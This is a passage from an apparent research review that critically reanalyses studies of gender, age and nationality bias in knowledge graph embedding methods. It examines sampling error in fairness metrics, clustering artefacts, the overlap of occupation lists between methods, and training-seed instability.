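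| People in the group | Expected gap for one occupation with a rate of 0.2 | Expected distance over six classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The reported distances for nationality on FB15k-237 range from 0.277 to 0.361. Under these assumptions, groups of 20 to 30 people would give distances of that size even with no bias. We don't know how large the groups were, but samples of Freebase consist largely of Americans, so most other nationalities probably had few people. Gender is less affected by this problem, so the evidence that its distance is real may be the best of the three attributes, even though the distance itself is the lowest.

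Chance inflates the gap less when there is a true difference. If half of the Swedes really were likely to receive the prediction "actor", random errors would raise the gap about as often as they lowered it, and the average would stay close to 0.3. Chance inflates the gap most for values that have no real link to profession, so an attribute with many of these harmless values looks harmful.

This calculation doesn't depend on the embedding method, so every method gets roughly the same inflation. The errors are also likely to go in the same direction. If six of the ten Swedes in the test set happen to be actors, any embedding that carries some information about professions will lead the classifier to predict "actor" for them unusually often. The results of four methods tested on the same ten people are therefore far from independent.

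Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common measures of the differences between groups overstate those differences on average. For the variance between groups, the expected overstatement equals the average sampling variance of the groups' scores. In a simulation, they divided 5,000 people into equal groups, from 5 groups up to 150. All six of their measures overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as the groups became more numerous and therefore smaller. An attribute with many values can therefore look more biased than one with few, even when the true differences are the same.

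Correcting for sampling error can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Before the correction, its true positive rate clearly seemed to differ between racial groups and between age groups. After it, the range of plausible differences included zero.

Small samples may have a greater effect on measures that depend on whether predictions are correct. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) finds that sample size alone biases common classification metrics, and therefore fairness measures such as predictive parity and equalised odds. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) reports experiments with classifiers that predict people's occupations. With training sets of 10,000 or 20,000 people, the gender gap in the true positive rate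 for surgeons was usually negative but positive in some samples. With the smallest training set, the classifier predicted only 41 surgeons in the test set. The demographic parity gap was more stable. This fits the Wikidata5m results, where the methods agreed more on demographic parity than on predictive parity.

A simple check would be to shuffle the nationalities among the people in the test set, which would remove any real link to profession, and compute the distance again. Any distance that remained would come from small groups. Keidar and colleagues did not do this, but they suggest a test of statistical significance as future work.

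### A split between North and South

Das and Soni compared four methods that are less alike: TransE, DistMult, CompGCN and GeKC. CompGCN builds each entity's vector by combining information from its neighbours in the graph, and GeKC turns a score function into a model of the probability of each triple. CompGCN still needs a score function from another method, such as TransE or DistMult, to rate triples, so it isn't a completely separate design.

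They trained a separate embedding for each of 21 "geographies", which are countries or larger regions such as "Arabia", the whole Arabian Peninsula. Before training, they removed the occupation links of half the people in each occupation, keeping the ratio of men to women the same. They then trained a neural network to predict whether a person had a given occupation from the vectors of the person, the relation "has occupation" and the occupation. They used 80% of the removed links, mixed with an equal number of false ones, to train the network and the remaining 20% to test it.

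They ran the whole procedure for gender and again for age, where "young" meant 19 to 45 and "old" meant 60 to 90. The average results over all occupations and places were:

| | TransE | DistMult | CompGCN | GeKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, gender | 86.5% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 93.0% |
| True positive rate, men / women | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| False positive rate, men / women | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
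| True positive rate, young / old | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| False positive rate, young / old | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.04 |

These classifiers are far more accurate than the one on FB15k-237, although answering yes or no is easier than choosing among six classes. The average gender gap varies considerably by method. With GeKC, the most accurate of the four, the classifier finds men's occupations 9 percentage points more often than women's. The gap is 4 points with TransE, 1 with DistMult and zero with CompGCN. An average of zero can still include biases in opposite directions that cancel out.

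The agreement appears one level up. Das and Soni labelled each occupation in each place as male-biased, female-biased or neutral, mainly according to which sex had the higher true positive rate. They described every place by its counts of these labels and let a clustering algorithm sort the places into groups. For gender, the groups were:

| Method | First cluster | Second cluster | Third cluster |
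|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Argentina, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Russia, Spain, UK, USA | Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea | Arabia, Brazil, Egypt, India, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey |
| DistMult | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Spain, UK, USA | Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea | Arabia, Egypt, India, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey |
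| CompGCN | Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Spain, UK, USA | Arabia, Argentina, Egypt, India, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey | none |
| GeKC | Argentina, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, UK, USA | Arabia, Brazil, Egypt, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Turkey | none |

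Das and Soni interpret this as a division between the Global North (the economically developed countries) and the Global South. Where there are three clusters, they count the first two as Northern. They find it surprising that methods that work so differently give the same result, and conclude that the result has a "universal underpinning".

The four methods agree a lot. Seven countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the USA) are in the first cluster under all four, and nine places never are. Only Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Russia and Spain are in it under some methods but not others. The clusters also differ in wealth. Depending on the method, average GDP per person is between about $43,000 and $50,000 in the first cluster and between about $12,000 and $21,000 in the Southern cluster.

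However, the clusters match the usual list of Northern countries less closely. That list includes 12 of the 21 places, among them Israel, New Zealand and South Korea. Even if we count the second cluster as Northern where Das and Soni do, the gender clusters put 16 to 19 places on the correct side, and the age clusters put 15 to 17. Calling every place Northern would get 12 right. Across the eight clusterings (four methods, each for gender and age), Brazil is classed as Northern six times and Argentina five times. Israel is classed as Northern four times, New Zealand three times and South Korea twice.

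### Wealth or the amount of data

The odd placement of these countries may have to do with how the vectors were built. Each occupation in a country adds 1 to one of five entries: male-biased by true positive rate, male-biased by false positive rate, the two female equivalents, and neutral. The country's vector is the sum, so it grows with the number of occupations.

In an invented example, country A has 100 occupations and the vector (40, 5, 35, 5, 15). Country B has the same proportions but 1,000 occupations, so its vector is (400, 50, 350, 50, 150). Country C has 100 occupations and leans the other way, with the vector (35, 5, 40, 5, 15). The ordinary distance between A and B is about 501, while the distance between A and C is about 7. A clustering algorithm that used this distance would group A with C rather than B, even though A's bias is identical to B's and opposite to C's.

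Dividing by the number of occupations, or comparing only the directions of the vectors, would remove this effect. Das and Soni say they used a hierarchical form of spectral clustering but don't mention either step. They do report the average cosine similarity between countries in each cluster, which compares the directions of their vectors. For vectors of counts, it runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical proportions). The average for the first TransE cluster is only 0.35. Its 11 countries apparently have rather different mixtures of biases, so they may have been grouped for another reason, and size is an obvious candidate. Das and Soni also note that places with more triples, such as the USA, Germany and France, have occupations in almost all the categories, unlike smaller ones such as Arabia and Israel.

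Occupation counts from an earlier study allow a rough test of this. Das and colleagues published the counts in 2023 for 12 of the same places, apparently using the same copy of Wikidata, since both papers describe an extract of 1.32 billion triples. The counts run from 200 in Arabia to 1,886 in the USA. Among these 12 places, the first CompGCN cluster contains exactly the eight with the most occupations, for both gender and age. The first DistMult cluster for gender contains exactly the top seven. The TransE and GeKC clusters match the counts less closely. For gender, both methods put Argentina (420 occupations) in the first cluster and leave out Brazil (527), and GeKC also leaves out Russia (676).

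The top seven are also the only ones of the 12 in the Global North, so the two explanations predict nearly the same clusters. Only Brazil, in eighth place, could distinguish them, and it is in the first cluster in five of the eight clusterings. By our count, a single cut-off below Brazil misplaces 11 of the 96 assignments (12 places in eight clusterings), while the division into North and South misplaces 13. This difference is too small to favour either explanation. A proper test would need the counts for all 21 places, especially New Zealand and South Korea, which are wealthy but may have relatively few people in Wikidata.

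The GDP figures don't settle the question either, because Wikidata has more entries on people from rich countries. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, counted people from the 50 most common countries of citizenship. Europeans made up 57% of these people but 9% of the world's population, North Americans 16% but 5%, and people from Asia 18% but 55%. A clustering based only on the amount of data would therefore also produce one rich group and one poor group.

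Rescaling the vectors would not entirely solve the problem, because the labels also depend on how many people there are. If an occupation in some country has ten women, about five lose their occupation link before training, and about one of those five ends up in the test set. The true positive rate for women is then either 0 or 1. With 50 men and 50 women, about five of each reach the test set. Suppose the classifier finds 90% of each sex on average. By our calculation, the two measured rates are equal 46% of the time, which satisfies the first half of the definition of a neutral occupation. With 200 of each in the test set, the rates must differ by less than 0.01 to satisfy it, which happens only about 20% of the time. So the share of occupations that count as neutral varies with the amount of data even when there is no bias.

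Another reason for doubt is that CompGCN sorts the 21 places into exactly the same two groups for age as for gender. If the clusters reflected how each society treats women, there would be no particular reason for age to produce the same division. A single factor could produce both, perhaps economic development, as Das and Soni believe, or the size of the dataset. If the factor is dataset size, the data would still explain why the methods agree, but through its quantity rather than any bias about gender or age.

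The results for individual occupations fit the North and South reading poorly. Das and Soni list the occupations that lean towards one sex in the North and towards the other in the South. They suggest that the occupations that are male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South are mostly intellectual or artistic, such as diplomat and songwriter, and that those with the reverse pattern are mostly physical, such as swimmer and basketball player. Under TransE, however, businessperson, photographer and physician are on both lists. This is possible because countries within a cluster differ, but it means that the clusters do not have a consistent bias for these jobs. The methods also contradict each other. Under GeKC, seven occupations are male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, but three of them (academic, swimmer and television presenter) are on TransE's list for the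 opposite pattern.

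## Do different methods pick out the same occupations?

Two methods can both link gender to occupation but differ in which occupations they associate with men or women. Most of the evidence on individual occupations comes from ranked lists based on the score-change measure, which shifts people's vectors towards "male" or "female" and records how each occupation's score changes.

### How closely TransE follows the counts

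In 2019, Fisher and colleagues published the 20 most male and 20 most female occupations for TransE embeddings of Wikidata, leaving out occupations with fewer than 20 holders. The male list starts with baritone, military commander, banker, racing driver and engineer. The female list starts with nun, feminist, soprano and suffragette, and also includes homekeeper, nurse, maid and fashion model. Both lists fit the facts in Wikidata well. Women outnumber men in all 20 female occupations, and men make up at least 88% of the holders of each of the 20 male ones. Men make up nearly four in five of all people whose gender Wikidata records.

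Fisher and colleagues describe the correlation between scores and counts as strong but imperfect. When they compared the ethnicities "Jewish" and "African American", for example, publisher was the sixth most "Jewish" occupation, although the graph had 18 African American publishers and only 16 Jewish ones. They conclude that the measure can reveal biases that a simple count would not.

But the graph also had 16,280 African American people and only 1,588 Jewish ones. Publishers therefore made up 1.0% of the Jewish group and 0.1% of the African American group, which is consistent with the score. By our count, 14 of the 20 occupations on the "Jewish" list had more African American holders than Jewish ones, but 13 of those 14 were held by a larger share of the Jewish group. The exception is restaurateur, with one Jewish holder (0.06%) and 21 African American ones (0.13%), and a single person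 is weak evidence that TransE distorted anything.

Another measure gives a clearer mismatch. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, trained TransE on a sample of Freebase and compared how well each occupation fitted the women and the men who held it. Animator came out as slightly female, although the graph had 1,342 male animators and 235 female ones. Singer came out as slightly male, although its holders were much more balanced, with 17,260 men and 13,155 women. However, this measure covers only people who already have the occupation, so TransE may place the few female animators unusually close to their occupation without being more likely to predict "animator" for other women.

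### TransE and ComplEx on the same graph

Fisher and colleagues also trained TransE and ComplEx on FB3M, another sample of Freebase. They left a systematic comparison to future work, but their published lists allow a rough one. The two sets of results are fairly comparable because both embeddings used 200 dimensions, 1,000 corrupted triples for each true one, and a dot product for the final score. The table shows the top ten occupations in each list. An asterisk marks those that are also in the other method's top 20 for the same gender.

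| Rank | Male, TransE | Male, ComplEx | Female, TransE | Female, ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseball umpire* | (entry without a name) | gravure idol* | gravure idol* |
| 2 | Holy Roman Emperor | detective | nude glamour model* | fitness professional |
| 3 | opera composer | trumpeter | nurse* | nude glamour model* |
| 4 | lighting director | gangster | fashion model* | showgirl* |
| 5 | surveying | private investigator | pin-up girl* | nun |
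| 6 | arranger | football manager | socialite* | socialite* |
| 7 | jockey | trombonist* | model | art model |
| 8 | impresario | session musician | housework | key hair stylist* |
| 9 | electrician | sailor | hair stylist | jewellery designer |
| 10 | Nordic combined skier | bodyguard | stripper | fashion model* |

By our count, the full lists share 12 of 20 female occupations, a Jaccard similarity of 12/28, or 0.43. They share only four of the 20 male ones (baseball umpire, trombonist, mafioso and statistician), a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11. No occupation is on the male list of one method and the female list of the other.

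Some overlap would occur by chance. Two random lists of 20 drawn from N occupations share 400/N on average. Fisher and colleagues do not give N, but their FB3M lists for gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality name about 160 different occupations, so N must be at least that large. The expected overlap is at most about 2.5, and an overlap of 12 is far beyond chance. An overlap of four is harder to judge because two random lists would share four or more occupations about 22% of the time if N were 160, but only about 1% of the time if N were 400.

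The overlap of 12 out of 20 probably understates how much TransE and ComplEx agree on female occupations. TransE has "hair stylist" and "registered nurse" where ComplEx has only "key hair stylist" and "nurse", and an exact comparison counts each unmatched title as a disagreement.

The weaker agreement on the male lists may be partly due to near-ties. Half of the occupations on TransE's male list had no female holders, so the counts give little reason to rank one above another. The scores in places 12 to 20 also run only from 0.097 to 0.095, and three of the four shared occupations are in this group. A tiny change in the scores could remove all three, or bring in others from just below the cut-off. The scores on TransE's female list are more spread out, with the score in 20th place less than half the score in first.

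### Four methods on FB15k-237

Keidar and colleagues published shorter lists in 2021, but for more methods. For each embedding of FB15k-237, they give the five occupations with the strongest link to each side of three comparisons: male and female, England and the United States, and English and Hindi. For gender, the lists were:

| Method | Most male | Most female |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | cinematographer, farmer, soldier, /m/0196pc, screenwriter | model, pin-up model, spokesperson, VJ, environmentalist |
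| DistMult | /m/0196pc, cinematographer, soldier, /m/01c8w0, mathematician | pin-up model, model, supermodel, /m/064xm0, Prime Minister of Canada |
| RotatE | /m/0196pc, cinematographer, inventor, /m/01c8w0, composer | model, pin-up model, supermodel, spokesperson, VJ |
| ComplEx | football player, politician, lawyer, architect, mathematician | television producer, comedian, Prime Minister of Canada, television director, dub actor |

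The codes are Freebase identifiers that the paper prints without names. TransE, DistMult and RotatE all have cinematographer and /m/0196pc on the male list, and model and pin-up model on the female list, but ComplEx has none of the four. The next table gives our count of the entries each pair of methods shares across all three comparisons.

| Pair | Male | Female | England | US | English | Hindi | Total of 30 |
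|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE and DistMult | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| TransE and RotatE | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| DistMult and RotatE | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| ComplEx and TransE | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| ComplEx and DistMult | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ComplEx and RotatE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The lists contain nearly 60 different occupations, so random lists would share at most about 2.6 entries out of 30. The three pairs without ComplEx share about half their entries, far more than expected by chance. TransE and DistMult, the least related pair, agree almost as often as DistMult and RotatE. ComplEx agrees with the others about as often as a random list would, and sometimes contradicts them. For example, theatrical producer has the strongest link to Hindi under ComplEx and to English under RotatE.

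Some of the shared entries are unlikely to reflect a social bias. Prime Minister of Canada is on the female list under both DistMult and ComplEx, although almost all its holders have been men. It is also on the Hindi list under TransE, DistMult and RotatE. Few people have held the office, so its vector depends on few occupation triples and could end up at the extremes for reasons unrelated to gender or language. Fisher and colleagues excluded occupations with fewer than 20 holders to reduce this kind of noise.

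### Is the ComplEx embedding faulty?

ComplEx is a surprising exception. DistMult is a special case of ComplEx, so we would expect the two to agree more than most pairs. ComplEx also agreed well with TransE on female occupations in the FB3M lists.

The accuracy figures are suspicious too. As the previous section noted, ComplEx ranked the right answer first for 18.3% of queries, and its top-three and top-ten shares were exactly the same. These shares normally differ. *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (2017) reports 59.9%, 75.9% and 84.0% for ComplEx on FB15k, the easier predecessor of FB15k-237. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) covers FB15k-237 itself. For relations that link many heads to many tails, as occupation does, it reports that ComplEx had the right tail in the top ten for 52.5% of queries and the right head for 37.0%.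 DistMult was within about a percentage point on both.

Tied scores could explain ComplEx's three identical figures. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) found that some neural methods give many candidates exactly the same score. In one example from FB15k-237, 8,520 wrong answers tied with the right one, so its rank could be anything from 1 to 8,521, depending on how the program broke ties. For CapsE, one such method, the share of right answers in the top ten was 58.6% when ties counted in its favour and 29.7% when they counted against it. If ComplEx had tied most candidates in large blocks, the right answer could have come either first or far below tenth, which would make the three figures the same. But the paper did not test ComplEx, and RotatE's results barely changed with the rule for ties.

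The ComplEx accuracy figures could also be misprints, in which case its unusual lists could still be a real result. The same table does contain an error. Keidar and colleagues report that the neural method ConvE ranks the correct answer first 18.4% of the time but in the top three only 17.5% of the time, which is impossible because every answer in first place is also in the top three. A training fault seems more likely to me, because it would explain both the accuracy figures and the lists, but a working ComplEx run on the same data would be much better evidence than either argument.

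### A comparison across 13 places

Das and colleagues (2023) made the largest direct comparison of occupation lists. They took people from 13 countries and regions in one copy of Wikidata, trained TransE and ComplEx, with DistMult as a further check, and ranked each place's occupations by score change. They conclude that the choice of method strongly affects which occupations appear most biased, and that embedding methods can alter the bias already in the data.

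Their evidence on the data is the rank deviation, the average of 1/r₁ − 1/r₂ described earlier, which compares an occupation's rank by data bias with its rank by score change. If a method kept the same 20 occupations at the top but reversed their order, the positive and negative differences would cancel and the deviation would be zero, so it mainly reflects occupations that drop out of the top 20.

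Its values are also hard to compare between places. A random ranking of N occupations has an expected deviation of

H₂₀/20 − H_N/N,

where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. By our calculation, this is 0.18 for the 1,886 occupations in the USA but only 0.13 for the 100 in Kenya. The same deviation can therefore mean a closer match to the data in the USA than in Kenya.

To compare the methods with each other, Das and colleagues calculated the Jaccard similarity of their top 20, top 50 and top 80 occupations, separately for men and women. These numbers also need a baseline, because two long lists from a small set must overlap. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, worked out a baseline for ecologists who want to know whether two species share more habitats than chance would produce. If each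 item enters one list with probability p₁ and the other, independently, with probability p₂, the expected similarity is

p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

For lists of K occupations out of N, both probabilities are K/N, so the formula becomes K/(2N − K). This is a close approximation for lists of fixed length. We calculated the values below from the occupation counts that Das and colleagues give for six of the places.

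| Place | Occupations | Chance, top 20 | Chance, top 50 | Chance, top 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Arabia | 200 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Argentina | 420 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Brazil | 527 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Russia | 676 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| USA | 1,886 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For the top 80 occupations, the observed similarities in Kenya were 0.70 for male occupations and 0.63 for female ones. In the USA they were 0.01 and 0.05. One of Kenya's values is above the chance baseline and the other is below it, while the female value for the USA is more than twice the chance level. Judged by the observed similarities alone, the methods would seem to agree very well in Kenya and hardly at all in the USA.

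Méroué and colleagues point out that for lists of equal length, the Jaccard similarity and the share of common items determine each other. If two lists of K occupations have similarity J, they share 2KJ/(1 + J) occupations. The Kenyan lists therefore share 66 male occupations and 62 female ones, while random lists would share 64 on average. Each list contains 80 of 100 occupations, so any two must share at least 60, and the similarity could not have been below 0.60. The comparison effectively depends on which 20 occupations each method leaves out. Random lists would share at least 66 occupations about 17% of the time and at most 62 about 18% of the time, so neither result is unusual.

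In the USA, the methods share one or two male occupations (the exact number is unclear because of rounding) and seven or eight female ones, where 3.4 would be expected by chance. Random lists would share at least seven about 5% of the time and at least eight about 2%, so this is only moderate evidence of agreement.

By our calculation, the two methods' top-80 lists of female occupations are more similar than expected by chance in every place except Kenya, while their lists of male occupations are at or below chance similarity in 11 of the 13 places. Fisher and colleagues' lists also agree more on female occupations than on male ones. But the 13 places are not independent tests. As explained earlier, an occupation's ComplEx score should be the same in every country, so the countries' ComplEx lists are selections from a single ranking. If the two methods agree about nurses and models, the same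 agreement can appear in every country where people hold those jobs.

### What near-chance agreement means

A low Jaccard similarity does not mean that two methods have opposite biases. It can also occur when many occupations fall just inside the top 80 under one method and just outside it under the other, for example 70th and 90th. The top 80 lists also leave out the rest of the ranking, so both methods may link most occupations to the same gender even if they disagree about the extremes.

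To see how much agreement a low value allows, suppose that two methods' scores for the 1,886 US occupations follow a bivariate normal distribution, so that a single correlation describes how closely they match. We calculated the expected overlap of their top 80 occupations:

| Correlation between the methods' scores | Shared occupations in the top 80 | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
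| 0.2 | 7.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 0.32 |

A similarity of 0.13 corresponds to a moderate correlation, although it looks low. The female value for the USA, 0.05, corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.2, and the male value gives no sign of a positive correlation. Real scores may have longer tails or many near-ties, so these correlations are only rough estimates. The US results would still be hard to reconcile with two methods that produce nearly the same ranking.

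We can't tell from these results why the rankings differ. The score functions may lead to different biases, one embedding may be poor, or the rankings may be so noisy that even running the same method again would not reproduce them. Near-chance agreement also doesn't show that the data is free of bias. The facts could contain a strong bias that one method reproduces and the other mostly loses.

A 2025 study by Das, Soni and colleagues shows a similar mix of agreement and disagreement, using true positive rates instead of score changes. It lists the occupations that lean towards men in the Global North and towards women in the Global South. TransE has 15 and DistMult has 12, and they share five: businessperson, physician, radio personality, teacher and diplomat. For the opposite pattern, TransE has 21 and DistMult has 11, and they share four. Random lists of these sizes, drawn from several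 hundred occupations, would usually share none or one. However, economist is on TransE's list for one pattern and DistMult's list for the other. The two methods also group the countries into different clusters, so some of the differences may come from the clusters rather than the occupations.

### Other differences between the methods

In the 2023 study, TransE used a distance and ComplEx used a product, which affects which occupations can reach the top of a list. Under ComplEx, the score change is proportional to the length of the occupation's vector. Suppose the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction is 0.9 times the vector's length for nurse and 0.5 times for actor. If both vectors have length 1, nurse has the larger change, 0.9 against 0.5. If actor's vector has length 4, its change is 2.0, which is larger than nurse's even though actor's vector is less closely aligned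 with gender. With a distance, the change does not scale with length in this way. Two embeddings could therefore place occupations in similar directions from "male" and "female" and still produce different lists.

Fisher and colleagues used a dot product for both methods, which removes this difference. That may be one reason their female lists agree much better than those of Das and colleagues, but the two studies also used different graphs and list lengths.

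Das and colleagues also used different numbers of corrupted triples per true triple for TransE and ComplEx, and they do not give the number for DistMult. With more corrupted triples, the model has more wrong answers to learn to score as false at each step, which can change where rarely mentioned occupations end up. The score function changed at the same time, so we cannot separate the two effects.

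The embeddings also differed in accuracy. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.77 for ComplEx and only 0.23 for DistMult, whereas the two were almost level on Wikidata5m. ComplEx contains DistMult as a special case, so it should be able to do at least as well, but a gap of 0.54 suggests that training or settings also contributed. DistMult often ranked the right answer low, so it may have learned less about who holds which job. Its list of biased occupations could therefore differ from ComplEx's simply because it is a worse model of the same facts.

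None of these studies published occupation lists from several runs of one method. Such lists would show how much agreement is possible. If two runs of TransE shared only ten of their 80 most female occupations in the USA, an overlap of seven or eight with ComplEx would be close to the maximum. If they shared 70, the same overlap would point to a real difference between the methods. Méroué and colleagues give some reason to expect instability, since most of the methods they retrained with a new seed changed their top prediction in roughly 40% of cases.

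## How much do embeddings differ by chance in training?

A difference between two methods means little until we know how much each method's embeddings vary when it is retrained. Runs differ because the starting vectors, the order of the triples and the entities in the corrupted triples are all random. Many methods also use dropout, which ignores a random part of the model at each step to keep it from memorising the data. The random seed fixes all these choices. Many sets of vectors fit a graph about equally well, and the seed affects which one training produces.

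### Equal accuracy, different predictions

In June 2026, Méroué and colleagues measured how much embeddings differ by chance for seven methods: TransE, RotatE, DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, a transformer and RGCN, which builds each entity's vector from those of its neighbours. They used FB15k-237, CoDEx-S (a small sample of Wikidata) and WN18RR (a sample of the lexical database WordNet). For each method and dataset, they tried up to 18 combinations of vector length and learning rate, then trained the most accurate one with five seeds. Standard software uses one seed for all random choices, so they wrote their own software with separate seeds for the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the corrupted triples and dropout.

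Prediction overlap is the share of the top K predictions that two runs have in common, averaged over all test queries. In an example from the paper, three runs answer two queries and K is 3. Runs 1 and 2 share two of their three predictions on each query, so their overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. Runs 2 and 3 share one prediction on the first query and none on the second, so their overlap is (1/3 + 0)/2, or 0.17. Yet all three runs have the same MRR, because MRR depends only on where each run ranks the right answer.

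Neighbour overlap applies the same idea to the vectors. For each entity, it compares the K nearest entities in the two runs and calculates the share they have in common, then averages that share over all entities. Comparing coordinates directly would not work, because two runs can arrange the entities identically except for a rotation.

Accuracy barely changed with the seed. On FB15k-237, the standard deviation of MRR over the five runs was at most 0.002 for every method tested. The clearest exception on the other datasets was RotatE on WN18RR, with an MRR of 0.326 ± 0.039. The predictions changed far more. Two RotatE runs shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten predictions on FB15k-237 and 2.3 on WN18RR. For nearly a quarter of the FB15k-237 queries, no entity was in the top ten of all five RotatE runs, and only 54 of 40,932 queries had the same ten every time. TransE was much steadier,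 with nearly eight shared predictions out of ten. The vectors also varied with the seed. Between two DistMult runs on FB15k-237, an entity kept on average 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbours.

These figures may exaggerate the instability for occupations. Half of the test queries hide the head of the triple, and a query such as (?, occupation, actor) can have hundreds of good answers, so two runs could pick ten different actors even if they disagree only slightly. A query for one person's occupation has fewer plausible answers, so the overlap may be higher, but the published figures combine all relations.

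Changing any one of four random choices (the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the corrupted triples or dropout) produced about as much instability as changing all four. Training with the same seeds on five different types of graphics processor (GPU) also produced about as much. Different chips can round sums slightly differently, which is probably enough to change the course of training. Publishing the seed therefore does not guarantee that someone with other hardware will get the same embedding.

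The least accurate settings for each method tended to be unstable, but the most accurate ones were not consistently more stable than those in the middle. A high MRR therefore does not guarantee that a second run would produce the same list of biased occupations.

### Conflicts over the right answer

An earlier study looked only at the right answers. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, tested six methods, including TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE. Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same query. For each method, they tuned a baseline model and retrained it with new seeds until they had ten runs whose Hits@10 was no more than one percentage point below the baseline's. Two runs conflict on a query if only one of them has the right answer in its top ten. On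 FB15k-237, the results were:

| Method | Hits@10 | Queries where at least one run conflicts with the baseline | Queries in conflict for the most different run | At least one conflict, after voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 45.5% | 38.5% | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| DistMult | 47.6% | 32.0% | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| ComplEx | 48.2% | 30.8% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| RotatE | 52.0% | 16.3% | 6.4% | 3.7% |

Across all six methods on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, between 8% and 39% of queries had at least one conflict. More runs can only increase this share, so the third column of figures is a better guide to what happens when someone retrains a model once.

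TransE is the least stable method here but was the most stable in the 2026 study. This is partly because the two studies measure different things. Two runs can agree that the right answer is in the top ten but disagree about the other nine. The training also differed. On FB15k-237, RotatE was the most accurate method for Zhu and colleagues but the least accurate for Méroué and colleagues. Stability seems to depend on how a method is trained as well as on its score function, so it isn't safe to assume that TransE gives repeatable bias scores.

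Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a run can conflict with the baseline. If the baseline has the right answer in its top ten for a share H of queries, a run whose share is within one percentage point of H can conflict with it on at most 2(1 − H) + 0.01 of queries. With H at 0.95, the limit is 11%. With H near one half, as on FB15k-237, the limit is about 100%, so it rules out almost nothing.

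The last column of the table shows the effect of combining ten runs by "range voting", which rescales each run's scores for a query to lie between −1 and 1 and then adds them. This reduced the share of queries with conflicts by 66% to 78% across the six methods. The benefit was more limited when Méroué and colleagues combined five runs at a time. The top-ten lists became more alike for every method but still differed. Voting also multiplies the computation needed for training, and it cannot make the neighbourhoods more consistent because it produces no new vectors.

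Rare relations and entities had more conflicts, with rank correlations between frequency and conflict of −0.35 for relations and −0.11 for entities. This is reassuring for occupation, which is a common relation in most graphs of people. Rare occupations are more of a concern, and many of the occupations at the extremes of the published bias lists have few holders.

### Do methods differ more from each other than from themselves?

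*Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, September 2026) compared 12 methods, nearly all of them trained with 20 seeds. Seven were embedding methods, including the four in the table above. The others included NBFNet, a neural network that makes predictions from paths between entities, and programs that extract explicit rules from the graph. The study counts a method as correct on a query if any of its runs ranked the right answer first. On FB15k-237, all 12 methods were correct on 10% of queries, none were correct on 38%, and some but not all were correct on the remaining 52%. NBFNet was the only correct method on 7% of queries.

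To compare individual runs, the study built a tree from the Jaccard similarity between the sets of queries that each run answered correctly. Runs of the same method formed tight clusters, so a method's design affects which queries it answers correctly, even across different seeds. DistMult and ComplEx were especially close, as their formulas would suggest, and the seven embedding methods shared a branch. But two NBFNet runs were about as far apart as runs of two different embedding methods. The size a difference between methods must reach to be meaningful therefore depends on which methods we compare.

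The "oracle" of the title gives a rough idea of how much the seed and the design each contribute. For every query, it keeps the best rank that any run in a group gave to the right answer. The more the runs differ in what they get right, the more the group improves on a single run. By our calculation from the FB15k-237 results, MRR averaged over the seven embedding methods is 0.34 for a single run and 0.46 for an oracle with 20 runs of the same method. An oracle with three runs of each method, 21 in all, reaches 0.51. Retraining one method adds about 0.12, and spreading the runs over all seven adds another 0.05. Training one design with different seeds can therefore produce much of the variety that we might attribute to different designs.

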